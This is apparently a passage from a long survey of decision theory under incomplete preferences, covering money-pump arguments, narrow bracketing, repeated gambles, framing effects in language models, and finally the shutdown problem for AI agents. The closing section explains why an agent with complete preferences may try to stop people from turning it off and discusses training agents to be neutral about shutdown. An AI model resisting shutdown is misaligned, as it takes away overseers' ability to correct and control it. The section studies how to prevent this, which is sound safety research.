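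Suppose a subject faces a lottery with a 0.55 chance of winning, and would rather toss a coin between that lottery and the left bet than have the lottery outright, and likewise for the right bet. Someone with complete preferences who likes mixtures should then also be happy to toss a coin between these two mixtures. But exactly one of the bets must win, so the combined mixture wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.525, whichever shape is larger. That is worse than the 0.55 the subject turned down, so a liking for mixtures can't explain both answers.

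Subjects reported at least one range in 41 percent of rounds. In 43 percent of those rounds, or about one sixth of all rounds, their answers conflicted with every model of complete preferences that allows a liking for mixtures, given a weak form of transitivity. In 53 percent of rounds, subjects behaved as expected utility theory predicts. The conflicts are good evidence that some gaps are real, but these are gaps in beliefs, because there was only one prize and dominance would have ranked every option if the odds had been known. For gaps in tastes about risk, the most direct evidence is still the answers that Nielsen and Rigotti collected. Halevy and colleagues object that Nielsen and Rigotti's method doesn't give subjects an incentive to answer truthfully, and that subjects who want to randomize can't train the algorithm to do so.

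No experiment based on choices alone could detect every gap in an agent's ranking. An agent that has gaps but always follows one fixed completion of its ranking makes the same choices, on every menu, as an agent whose actual ranking is that completion.

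## Trading away and buying back: the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of choices that no single completion would recommend. Suppose an agent in the rescue case has a 0.5 chance of saving the thousand. It can swap this for the attempt to save the ten, and then swap that for a 0.5 chance of saving 999 people. Dominance ranks neither pair of options, so the stochastic dominance theory seems to permit both swaps. But the agent then has a 0.5 chance of saving 999 people when it could have kept a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000.

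As a decision tree, this is a fork with another fork on one of its branches. At the first fork, one branch ends with the attempt to save the thousand and the other leads to the second fork. There, one branch ends with the ten and the other with the 999. The agent therefore has three plans:

| Plan | Final prospect |
|---|---|
| Keep the thousand | 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 |
| Swap once | 10 lives with probability 0.51 |
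| Swap twice | 999 lives with probability 0.5 |

Keeping the thousand dominates swapping twice. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump* because in the usual examples the agent loses money each time through. Ruth Chang described a pump with this structure in 1997.

The loss can be much larger than one life, and it can grow as the gaps in an agent's preferences widen. Dominance doesn't rank a 0.51 chance of saving ten people against a 0.5 chance of saving either eleven or a thousand. The agent could therefore swap a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand for a 0.51 chance of saving ten, then swap that for a 0.5 chance of saving eleven.

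A complete ranking that respects dominance prevents this. If an agent ranks the thousand above the ten, it refuses the first swap. If it ranks the ten at least as high as the thousand, it must rank the ten above the 999, so it refuses the second.

### From a possible loss to a forced one

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including *completeness*, which rules out preferential gaps. A money-pump argument has to describe a situation in which otherwise rational agents with the disputed preferences pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they know every offer in advance. Completeness is especially important because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume it.

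The best-known money pumps exploit cyclic preferences. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a candidate with an offer of a full professorship prefers a better-paid assistant professorship to the full one, an associate professorship to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. A dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the original contract and $60 less.

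The candidate prefers each new contract to the last, whereas the agent in the rescue case has no preference for making either swap and may stop at any point. Gustafsson therefore calls this kind of pump *non-forcing*. It is also a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent may keep the ten.

Gustafsson argues that the agent should nevertheless refuse the first swap. Swapping twice is irrational, because the agent gives up something for nothing. If its beliefs and preferences are rational, one of the swaps must be a mistake. The second swap, from the ten to the 999, can't be the mistake, because the thousand is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer the ten to the 999. So the mistake is giving up the thousand in the first swap. Whether that is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so giving up the thousand is irrational even for an agent that would then keep the ten.

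The general principle is *precaution*: don't give up X for a choice between a soured X and some Y that you don't prefer to the soured X. An agent that follows it escapes the two-swap pump, but Gustafsson then uses precaution to build a pump that forces a loss. In the rescue version, the agent starts with the thousand and knows that it will get up to four offers:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
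|---|---|---|
| First | 999 lives with probability 0.5 | Second offer |
| Second | 998 lives with probability 0.5 | Third offer |
| Third | 10 lives with probability 0.51 | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | 9 lives with probability 0.51 | It keeps the thousand |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, using predictions of its later choices to make its earlier ones. It has no preference between the nine and the thousand, so it might accept the nine. If it declines the ten, it could therefore end up with the nine, which is worse, and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the ten. So it should accept the ten as a precaution.

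At the second offer, the agent is in effect choosing between the 998 and the ten, and it might take either. If it declines the 999, it could therefore end up with the 998, and it couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the 999. So it accepts the 999 at once, although it could have kept the thousand by declining every offer.

The same reasoning applies if the first offer is a 0.5 chance of saving twelve people and the second is a 0.5 chance of saving eleven. A cautious agent then gives up a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand people for a 0.5 chance of saving twelve. An agent with no foresight would do better at the first offer, because it would compare twelve with a thousand and refuse. The cautious agent is forced into the loss because it has foresight and also distrusts its own later choices.

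Gustafsson also describes a non-forcing money pump that precaution can't prevent. The agent first chooses between two branches. One leads to a choice between the 999 and the ten, and the other to a choice between the thousand and the nine. On either branch, the agent may end up with a worse version of something it could have had on the other.

### Which assumption does the work

The table lists the assumptions behind the argument and where each one enters.

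| Assumption | Content | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap between two options survives some souring of at least one of them | Both pumps |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other | Both pumps |
| Principle of Unexploitability | Don't follow a plan that ends with a soured version of what you would get by refusing every offer | Both pumps |
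| Decision-Tree Separability | Only what the agent can still reach affects whether a choice is rational | Both pumps |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Giving up X and then taking a soured X is an irrational sequence | Precaution |
| Rational Decomposition | If a sequence is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, some choice in it is irrational | Precaution |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does later | Precaution |
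| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and acts on the predictions, at least wherever it can get without an irrational choice | Forced loss |
| Possibility of the pump | Someone could face the four offers | Forced loss |
| Preferential Invulnerability | If some possible situation forces agents with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are always irrational | Forced loss |

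The forced loss also depends on the assumptions behind precaution, unless we accept precaution without an argument. In the rescue case, the two assumptions about souring follow from dominance, because it doesn't rank the 999 against the ten or the nine against the thousand.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged Rational Decomposition. Suppose one completion ranks the ten above the thousand and another ranks the 999 above the ten. Each swap is best on one of these completions, but no single completion ranks both swaps as best. Rabinowicz concludes that the sequence can be irrational although neither swap is. Gustafsson replies that agents act one step at a time, so a ban on the sequence can't guide them unless it rules out some step.

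Precaution is hardest to accept when the agent knows what it will do next. If it is certain that it would keep the ten, it runs no risk of ending up with the 999, yet under precaution it still may not give up the thousand. Gustafsson replies that the argument for precaution does not depend on any assumption about the agent's beliefs. Gustafsson adds that the objection would succeed if it were irrational for the agent to break its own tie-breaking rule, but that this would contradict Decision-Tree Separability.

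The dispute therefore depends on whether separability holds. Because of separability, the agent may take the 999 after giving up the thousand in the two-swap pump, and may take the nine after declining the ten in the pump with four offers. If what the agent had already turned down made those choices irrational, the argument for precaution would fail, and so would the case for accepting the ten or the 999.

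### Never take less than you turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes such a rule: if the agent has turned down some option X, it doesn't choose any option it ranks strictly below X. An agent that has given up the thousand may therefore keep the ten but may not take the 999. The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, since it doesn't prefer the 999 to the ten.

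The rule also defeats the pump with four offers. After declining the 999, the agent can't take the 998, and after declining the ten, it can't take the nine. Declining the first offer can therefore lead only to the ten or the thousand. Neither is worse than the 999, and the thousand is better, so an agent that expects to follow the rule can safely decline the 999.

Thornley proves that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turns down A and then chooses between B and C. It would turn down A only if at least one of B and C was not worse than A. For the rule to conflict with its preferences, the agent would have to prefer B to C while the rule excluded B for being worse than A and so required C. But then C would also be worse than A by transitivity,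 and the agent wouldn't have turned A down.

The knowledge assumption matters because without it the rule can exclude every available option. Suppose an agent gives up the thousand for the ten, then unexpectedly loses the ten and has to choose between the 999 and the 998. The rule excludes both, because the agent turned down the thousand, which is better than either. Thornley says that in such cases we can blame the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

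*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this reply, and concludes that rational agents need not behave as expected utility maximizers.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley's main target is an argument about artificial intelligence. Several writers on AI safety had claimed that *coherence theorems* show an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They inferred that advanced AI systems would be expected utility maximizers, because such systems would avoid dominated strategies.

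Thornley goes through the theorems that these writers cite and finds this claim in none of them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if it satisfies the theorem's axioms, and it isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

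A commenter replied with a short theorem. If an agent assigns a price to every switch between two possible worlds, and no cycle of switches makes it pay, then its preferences can't be cyclic. But as the commenter acknowledged, an agent that has a price for every switch already has complete preferences. The commenter also agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but objected that the definition was odd.

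So the two sides disagreed mainly about what to call a coherence theorem. None of the theorems they discussed derives completeness solely from the assumption that an agent avoids dominated strategies. Gustafsson does argue for completeness, but his argument needs contestable assumptions such as separability. It also concerns what rationality requires, whereas Thornley's question is what advanced systems will do.

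### A rule for choosing plans

Thornley's rule excludes single options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule for whole plans. It is based on *strong maximality*, which Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Strong maximality eliminates an option if the agent prefers another to it, and then eliminates any option that the agent finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. The second step matters only if preferences aren't transitive. The dominance ranking is transitive, so for it strong maximality is the same as the maximality of the previous case.

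Under Petersen's *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, a plan is permissible at a choice point if and only if:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- no other plan that meets this condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

In the two-swap pump, keeping the thousand and swapping once are both permissible at the start, but swapping twice isn't, because keeping the thousand dominates it. At the second fork, the ten and the 999 both meet the first condition, but only the ten was part of a permissible plan, so the agent must keep it.

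Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit that. Petersen's main theorem is that agents who follow the rule are both. The only requirement is that their preferences be *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that if an agent considers each option in a cycle at least as good as the next, it considers none strictly better than the next. Petersen also extends the result to trees with chance events between the choices, which are discussed in the next case.

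When preferences are transitive and there are no such chance events, the proof is short. A plan that no alternative beats at the start is still unbeaten when fewer alternatives remain, so it stays permissible. Now suppose the agent later considers a plan that wasn't permissible at the start. The permissible plan the agent has been following is still available and was more choiceworthy earlier, so the second condition excludes the impermissible one. The agent therefore ends up with something that was undominated from the start.

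Petersen shows that without the second condition, strong maximality doesn't guarantee opportunism, even for agents that use backward induction. This is because maximality violates expansion consistency, as in the previous case. It permits both the ten and the 999 when they are the only options, but when the thousand is also available, it still permits the ten but forbids the 999.

However, the theorem measures losses only by the agent's own preferences. An agent that follows dominance alone has so few preferences that it can give up a great deal without a loss in this sense. It may swap a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 people for a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001, which lowers the average number saved from 500 to about 10. Both Thornley's rule and Petersen's allow this swap because neither prospect dominates the other. An agent with no preferences at all could never have such a loss, so being safe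 from money pumps isn't much evidence that an agent chooses well.

### Whether past options give a reason

Gustafsson considers a policy much like these rules, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but denies that it does. Once the thousand is out of reach, losing it is a sunk cost, and the agent has no preference between the ten and the 999, so it is hard to see why taking the 999 would be irrational.

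Gustafsson makes the same point in an online reply to Thornley. Even an agent that remembers what it turned down has no reason to rule out the 999 when choosing between the ten and the 999, because the ten doesn't dominate it.

The objection is stronger when lives are at stake. Imagine two rescuers who each have a choice between the ten and the 999. Ann has just given up a chance to save the thousand, while Ben never had one. Thornley's rule lets Ben try for the 999 but forbids Ann from doing so, although the same people are in danger and have the same chances of being saved. It would be appalling to tell the 999 that Ann can't try to save them because she could have tried to save one more person.

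But much of that reaction comes from thinking that Ann should prefer the 999 to the ten. If she does, the rule never applies, because she would also prefer the thousand to the ten and wouldn't have given it up. If she has no preference, she needs some way to pick, and a coin toss wouldn't give her a reason for the option it selected either. A habit of never taking less than she turned down at least protects her from sure losses, and it never requires her to choose an option she considers worse than another available one.

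Gustafsson is right that Ann wouldn't be irrational to take the 999. But the pump with four offers forces a loss only if the agent could take the nine without being irrational and also treats that possibility as a danger. An agent that reliably follows Thornley's rule can predict that it won't take the nine, so it has no reason to accept the 999 as insurance. Gustafsson's precaution would still require it to accept, which is a better reason to reject precaution than to reject gaps in the agent's preferences. The pump shows that agents with gaps may lose something if they treat each choice separately, but it doesn't show that having gaps is irrational.

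### Memory and defaults

An agent can follow Thornley's or Petersen's rule only if it keeps a record of its plan or of what it has turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's treatment of cyclic preferences seems to assume agents without such a record, and points out that an agent could look at the whole tree before choosing. Separability doesn't assume forgetfulness, as Gustafsson's reply to Thornley makes clear, but agents who do forget are at risk. If an agent remembers nothing and tosses a fair coin at each fork of the two-swap pump, it ends up with the 999 a quarter of the time.

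Forgetful agents can also protect themselves by keeping whatever they hold unless they prefer the offer. An agent with this policy turns down all four offers in Gustafsson's pump and keeps the thousand. But if it doesn't look ahead, it can miss improvements. Suppose it could swap the thousand for the ten, and then the ten for a 0.5 chance of saving 1,001 people. It would refuse the ten and so never reach the 1,001. In Petersen's terms, it is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

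An agent that follows a fixed completion of its preferences avoids both problems without having to remember past offers. For example, an agent that always chooses the higher average never takes the 999 when it could have kept the thousand, and it goes through the ten to reach the 1,001 if it knows the tree. Complete preferences therefore give a practical advantage to agents that can't keep a plan in mind, but an agent can get the same advantage by acting on a completion without having complete preferences.

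### Acting as if preferences were complete

Some critics think that history-sensitive rules also amount to acting on a completion of the agent's preferences. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the AI researcher John Wentworth objects that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

Petersen replies that an agent can choose an option without having to choose it. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water, and may do so next time.

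The difference in behaviour can appear when an agent gets unexpected offers. Suppose an agent trades the thousand for the ten, expecting no more offers. It is then offered a 0.51 chance of saving eleven people in exchange for the ten, and it accepts because the eleven dominates the ten. Finally, it is offered the thousand in exchange for the eleven and accepts again. Thornley's rule allows every step, and the agent ends up with what it had at the start. But no complete and transitive ranking that respects dominance fits these choices, because it would have to rank the ten at least as high as the thousand and the thousand at least as high as the eleven. It would then rank the ten at least as high as the eleven, which dominates it.

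Wentworth's objection is still partly right. Once an agent has given up a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand people for the ten, Thornley's rule makes it refuse a 0.5 chance of saving any smaller number, so it acts as if it preferred the ten to a 0.5 chance of saving 999. It can still choose either the ten or a 0.49 chance of saving 1,001 people, because the option it gave up doesn't dominate that gamble. The rule therefore removes some of the gaps in the preferences the agent acts on, but not all of them. A later case covers how many remain as an AI agent makes more choices.

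The stochastic dominance theory permits the swap at each fork of the two-swap pump, so it needs an addition to avoid the pump. If the agent applies the theory to whole plans at the start, the theory forbids the plan to swap twice. But an agent that gives up the thousand and then reapplies the theory at the second fork, considering only the plans still open to it, may take the 999. To rule that out, the theory must also require the agent to keep comparing its plans with those it can no longer follow.

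## Two bets taken together: judging whole plans or single choices

An agent can also end up with a dominated prospect by making two unrelated choices separately, without giving up anything it already held. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to look at both of these choices and then pick one option from each:

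| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: gain $240 | B: gain $1,000 with probability 0.25, otherwise nothing |
| Second choice | C: lose $750 | D: lose $1,000 with probability 0.75, otherwise nothing |

Neither choice includes a dominated option. Only B offers a chance of winning $1,000, but A is more likely to pay at least $240. Only D offers a chance of avoiding a loss, but C rules out losing more than $750. Of the students, 84 percent took A and 87 percent took D. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's theory that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

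If the gambles are independent, the four possible pairs have these prospects:

| Pair | Combined prospect | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Lose $510 for sure | −$510 |
| A and D | Gain $240 with probability 0.25, otherwise lose $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | Gain $250 with probability 0.25, otherwise lose $750 | −$500 |
| B and D | Gain $1,000 with probability 1/16, lose $1,000 with probability 9/16, otherwise nothing | −$500 |

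B and C together offer the same chances as A and D, with $10 more on each outcome, so they dominate A and D. No other pair dominates another. Yet 73 percent of the students chose A and D, and only 3 percent chose B and C. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 86 people to choose directly between the two combined prospects, all of them chose the dominant one.

### Who ends up with a dominated pair

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) use *narrow bracketing* to mean making each choice without regard to the others. They repeated the experiment in London with stakes of up to £10, and 28 percent of those who played for real money chose A and D. With hypothetical payoffs a hundred times larger, 54 percent did, and so did 66 percent in a representative American survey. Other participants chose among the four combined prospects instead. None of those playing for real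 money chose the dominated one, and only 6 percent of the survey respondents did.

Narrow bracketing doesn't explain every such mistake. In another problem, people could refuse or accept an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and then had to choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and taking the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Taking the first gamble and the sure loss gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100, which dominates the other combination. Even when shown the combined prospects, 29 percent chose the dominated one, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation.

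Their main theorem concerns the *risk premium*, which is a gamble's average payoff minus the sure amount that the agent considers equally good. Suppose an agent's risk premium for a gamble is $30, but falls to $10 if we add the same amount to every payoff. The agent will turn down the original gamble for a sure sum $29 below its average, but will take the improved gamble over a sure sum $11 below its average. If it had made the opposite choice both times, it would have faced the same risk and received $18 more in total, whatever the outcome.

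A pair like this exists for every narrow bracketer who has complete preferences and prefers more to less, unless adding a fixed amount to all payoffs never changes the risk premium. Among expected utility maximizers, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (exponential utility or risk neutrality) meet that condition. So a narrow bracketer can choose dominated pairs even with a complete and consistent ranking. Acting on one fixed completion is enough to escape the money pump, but to avoid dominated pairs the agent must also apply that completion to its total payoff or use one with constant absolute risk aversion.

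The theorem doesn't cover an agent that follows dominance alone, because such an agent lacks complete preferences. But this agent can lose far more. Suppose the sure options are a gain of $1 and a loss of $1. If the agent considers each choice separately, it may take the sure $1 over B, and D over the sure loss. It then has a 0.25 chance of gaining $1 and otherwise loses $999. The opposite choices would have given it a 0.25 chance of gaining $999 and otherwise a loss of $1, which is $998 better in either case.

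### Undominated plans and their parts

The agent can avoid such losses by following a *plan-level rule*, which applies stochastic dominance to the final totals of whole plans. The agent must choose a plan that is undominated at the start and stick to it. A *stepwise rule* compares only the plans still open at each choice. The plan-level rule is stricter because an agent who follows it also satisfies the stepwise rule. If a plan is undominated, so is every continuation of it that the agent has some chance of reaching.

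To prove this, suppose a plan reaches some choice point with probability q, which is greater than zero, and that another continuation from there dominates the plan's own. For any payoff level x, the plan's chance of a total of at least x is

q × (the chance of at least x if the agent reaches the point) + (1 − q) × (the chance of at least x if it doesn't).

Switching to the better continuation leaves the second term unchanged, never lowers the first term, and raises the first term for at least one x. The revised plan therefore dominates the original.

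The proof assumes that nothing before or outside that point depends on what the agent would do there. The assumption fails if, for instance, someone predicts the agent's choice and makes the offer only if they like the prediction. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* handles such cases with an agent that reasons backwards from its last choice.

The converse is false. Suppose the students choose between A and B first and between C and D afterwards, and no gamble pays out until the end. Someone who has chosen A then chooses between a sure loss of $510 from A and C and the combined prospect of A and D. Neither dominates the other, so D is an undominated continuation and the stepwise rule permits it. The plan-level rule doesn't permit D, because A followed by D is a dominated plan.

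Judging a bet on its own can also be too strict. In the opening section's example, the Tails ticket, which pays $2 on tails, dominates the Heads ticket, which pays $1 on heads. But suppose someone already owns a Tails ticket for the same toss and may add one more ticket. Adding the Heads ticket gives them a total of $1 or $2, and adding a second Tails ticket gives them nothing or $4. Neither total dominates the other, so the Heads ticket is a reasonable hedge. This can't happen when the bet already owned is independent of the new ones, because adding the same independent payoff to two options preserves dominance between them.

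### A hundred coin tosses

Applying dominance to whole plans still leaves many of them unranked. In a well-known bet associated with the economist Paul Samuelson, a fair coin toss wins $200 or loses $100. Many people would refuse a single toss but accept a hundred independent ones, which win $5,000 on average. The chance of losing any money is then about 1 in 2,300, and the chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 1 in 62,000. But accepting doesn't dominate refusing, because there is still a chance, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of losing every toss and so $10,000. Adding more tosses never changes this, because some chance of a loss always remains, while refusing them all carries none.

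Repetition does produce dominance in some other cases. Suppose one ticket pays $1 with probability 0.6 and $4 otherwise, while another pays nothing or $3 with equal probability. Neither dominates, because the $3 ticket is more likely to pay at least $3. Two tickets of each kind are also unranked, but three of the first kind dominate three of the second:

| Chance of a total of at least | $3 | $6 | $9 | $12 |
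|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three $1-or-$4 tickets | 1 | 0.784 | 0.352 | 0.064 |
| Three $0-or-$3 tickets | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) describes a general condition, due to Aubrun and Nechita, under which enough repetitions of X dominate the same number of repetitions of Y. The condition is that every agent with constant absolute risk aversion, whether risk-averse or risk-seeking, values X more than Y, and that X's worst outcome is better than Y's worst and X's best outcome is better than Y's best. Samuelson's bet doesn't meet this condition when compared with declining it, because its worst outcome is a loss.

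Repeating the toss can't make accepting dominate refusing, but a modest amount of background uncertainty can. If the rest of the agent's wealth follows an independent Laplace distribution with a 95 percent range of about ±$620 or more, accepting even one toss dominates refusing it. Without such uncertainty, the argument for taking the hundred tosses needs premises beyond dominance.

### What Zhao adds to dominance

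Zhao gives an example in which a health official can either save 400 people for certain or take a gamble that saves 1,000 with probability 0.5. Plenty of people would save the 400. But if officials around the world face a hundred such choices with independent results, always gambling saves 50,000 people on average, while always choosing the certain option saves 40,000. The chance that always gambling saves no more than 40,000 is only about 2.8 percent. Zhao thinks nearly all of us would want every official to gamble, and infers that each official should.

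The argument needs premises about the series, about attitudes to risk, and about what a preference over a series implies for a single choice. The series must be long, its risks must be independent, and no decision's stakes can outweigh those of all the others. Without independence, one toss could settle all hundred of Samuelson's bets. The agent would then win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and Zhao accepts that nobody who refused the single bet would accept that gamble.

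These conditions exclude the tiny chances of enormous payoffs that make maximizing expected value hard to accept. An agent that takes a thousand independent gambles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^52 lives, has about a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. If it instead saves ten people for certain each time, it saves 10,000. So an agent can prefer high averages across a series of ordinary risks without being committed to such gambles, even though maximizing expected value would require them.

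For attitudes to risk, Zhao relies on a theorem by the economist Stephen Ross. An agent accepts any long enough, well-behaved series of independent gambles with positive averages if the disutility of a loss grows more slowly than every exponential function of its size. Zhao describes agents who fail this condition as extraordinarily risk-averse, and gives an example whose absolute risk aversion is about 1.4 per dollar. But every risk-averse agent with exponential utility fails it, including one with a coefficient of 0.00001 per dollar, which was a mild degree of caution for the Kansas farmers. Among expected utility maximizers, agents with exponential utility are also the only risk-averse ones who can make independent choices separately without risking a dominated combination. If their coefficient is above about 0.0048 per dollar, they refuse Samuelson's bet whether it is offered once or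 a million times.

Ross's theorem compares accepting a series with refusing it. To compare a risky series with a safe one, Zhao imagines an agent who already has the safe series and swaps it for the risky one. The theorem assumes a fixed starting point, but the safe series saves more people as it gets longer, so this agent's starting point keeps rising. Suppose the official's utility for saving n people is 1 − e^(−n/1000), and any net loss of life counts in proportion to its size. This official meets Zhao's condition on losses. Saving 400 people for certain has a utility of 0.330, against 0.316 for the gamble, and the safe policy remains better after any number of repetitions. Zhao's conclusion therefore needs a stronger limit on risk aversion, covering gains as well as losses.

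Zhao's argument matters more for the official, whose caution looks reasonable in a single case, than for the rescue case, since only very odd utility functions favour the ten there.

### When departing from the plan is permissible

Zhao's remaining premise is that an agent should do what its preferred plan prescribes, even if it would prefer something else when considering that choice alone. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. Under *sophisticated choice*, an agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best plan it expects to carry out. Zhao gives an everyday case for sophistication. If you know you would make a scathing remark at an old acquaintance's talk, you should stay away, even though attending and asking a friendly question would be better.

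But Zhao argues that sophistication goes wrong over a long series of risks. Suppose an agent prefers always gambling to always playing safe, but prefers the safe option whenever it expects to play safe from then on. It will play safe at the last choice, so it will play safe at the one before, and so on back to the first. It ends up always playing safe, even though it prefers always gambling and could easily have done that.

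This can't happen to an expected utility maximizer who considers its total winnings at every step. Take an agent whose utility equals its net winnings, except that net losses count 2.5 times as much. It refuses one toss of Samuelson's bet, which has an expected utility of −25, but accepts two, which have a combined expected utility of +25. It needs no resolve to take the second toss. If it won the first, it can no longer finish with a loss, and if it lost the first, the second gives it an even chance of finishing $100 ahead. Resolute and sophisticated choice therefore lead this agent to the same actions, though they differ for agents who consider each gamble in isolation and for some agents who violate expected utility theory.

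Zhao's argument has another gap. It compares always choosing the higher average with always choosing the lower one, and beating that single alternative doesn't make a plan the best available. If the same agent is offered four tosses, taking all four is worse than taking the first three and refusing the fourth if the agent has broken even by then, which happens three times in eight. The objection matters most for short series. Over a hundred tosses, refusing the last one after breaking even adds less than a cent to the agent's expected utility, measured in dollars of gain.

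Resolve is more useful to an agent with preferential gaps. Suppose an agent that follows dominance alone faces the paired problem one choice at a time and plans to take A and then C. Once it has taken A, it has no preference between C and D, so departing from the plan seems permissible, but taking D would leave it with the dominated pair. A resolute agent takes C without acting against any preference. A sophisticated agent that can't rely on itself to take C can avoid the dominated pair by choosing B, since both continuations of B are undominated, but it then gives up the only plan that limits its loss to $510.

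Zhao defends resolve by comparing it to exercising for one's future health. Zhao suggests that an agent that won't put its long-term preferences ahead of its momentary ones doesn't fully think of itself as existing over time. The comparison fits the agent in the paired problem badly. Someone who exercises has a benefit still to come, but once the agent has chosen A, it doesn't consider C any better than D. Resolve benefits the agent earlier, when it chooses A, because that choice is safe only if the agent can count on itself to take C.

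Resolve also makes the right choice depend strangely on the agent's circumstances. In the same outbreak, an official at the start of a career, with a long series of decisions ahead, should gamble on saving the 1,000, while one about to retire may save the 400. Zhao accepts this and points out that promises also make past commitments relevant to what we should do now. McClennen argued that every method has some such drawback. Agents who replan at each step may change plans halfway, sophisticated agents may reject a plan they would have picked if they could settle everything at the start, and resolute agents can't treat each choice as if it had no history.

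### Which choices belong to one plan

An agent that applies dominance to plans has to decide how many choices to include in each plan. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, model people who sort their sources of income into groups, value each group at the sure sum they consider as good as its combined income, and add up these values. If sources in different groups may be correlated, these people are guaranteed to respect dominance only if their preferences can be described by a model with all the sources in one group. Merging groups makes dominance easier to satisfy, so in principle a plan should cover every choice that affects the same total.

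No agent that runs for years can compare all of its possible plans. A hundred yes-or-no choices can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways, even without counting plans that respond to events, and the agent can't plan for offers it doesn't foresee. It can ignore results that are already settled, because adding a fixed sum to every option's payoff never changes which one dominates. But it must keep track of its unsettled gambles as well as its plan.

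Copies of an agent that work separately have the same problem even if each has a perfect memory. Suppose a cautious copy takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing, and a bold copy takes an independent coin flip for the same amounts over a sure $45. Together they receive $40 or $140. If they had each made the opposite choice, they would have received $45 or $145.

*Monotone additive statistics* considers pairs of agents with complete, transitive and continuous preferences who prefer more to less. It shows that their separate choices between independent gambles never combine into a dominated result if and only if both agents value gambles in the same way, and that way is a weighted average of the values that agents with constant absolute risk aversion would assign. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that if the gambles may be correlated, a narrow bracketer can be led into a dominated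 combination unless it is risk-neutral.

Some language models show the pattern behind the popular choice of A and D. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Gernand (2026) gave risky choices to six older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. When the models had no other information about the options, they chose the safe one 27 to 79 percentage points less often if the wording described losses rather than gains. If one copy of such a model chose between A and B and another chose between C and D, they would probably tend to choose A and D. Gernand didn't test paired bets, however.

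Zhao's argument has a version for many agents, in which each should follow the rule they would all prefer everyone to follow. A person might object that their own choice won't affect what anyone else does. Zhao replies that people in identical positions have no grounds for exempting themselves. The objection is weaker for copies of one model, because whoever trains the model largely sets the rule for all of them.

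But copies are less likely to face independent risks. If they all misjudge the odds in the same way, their gambles may fail together, as if one coin toss had settled all hundred of Samuelson's bets. Each copy then has as much reason for caution as a single agent deciding whether to risk $10,000 for a chance of winning $20,000.

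## Agents trained to be neutral about shutdown: incompleteness as a safety feature

People who train an artificial agent can influence which options it has preferences between, and they may want it to have no preference about when it shuts down. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so it may try to stop people from turning it off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have a preferential gap between any two runs that end at different times.

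### Why complete preferences cause trouble

The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves a simple theorem that shows why this is hard if the agent's preferences are complete.

Suppose an agent's goal is to make money, so it prefers a long run that earns $2 to an equally long run that earns $1. If the agent is indifferent between some shorter run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the shorter one. If it is instead indifferent between the shorter run and the $2 run, it must prefer the shorter run to the $1 run. The same reasoning applies to long runs that earn $3, $4 and so on, so the agent can be indifferent between the shorter run and at most one of the long runs.

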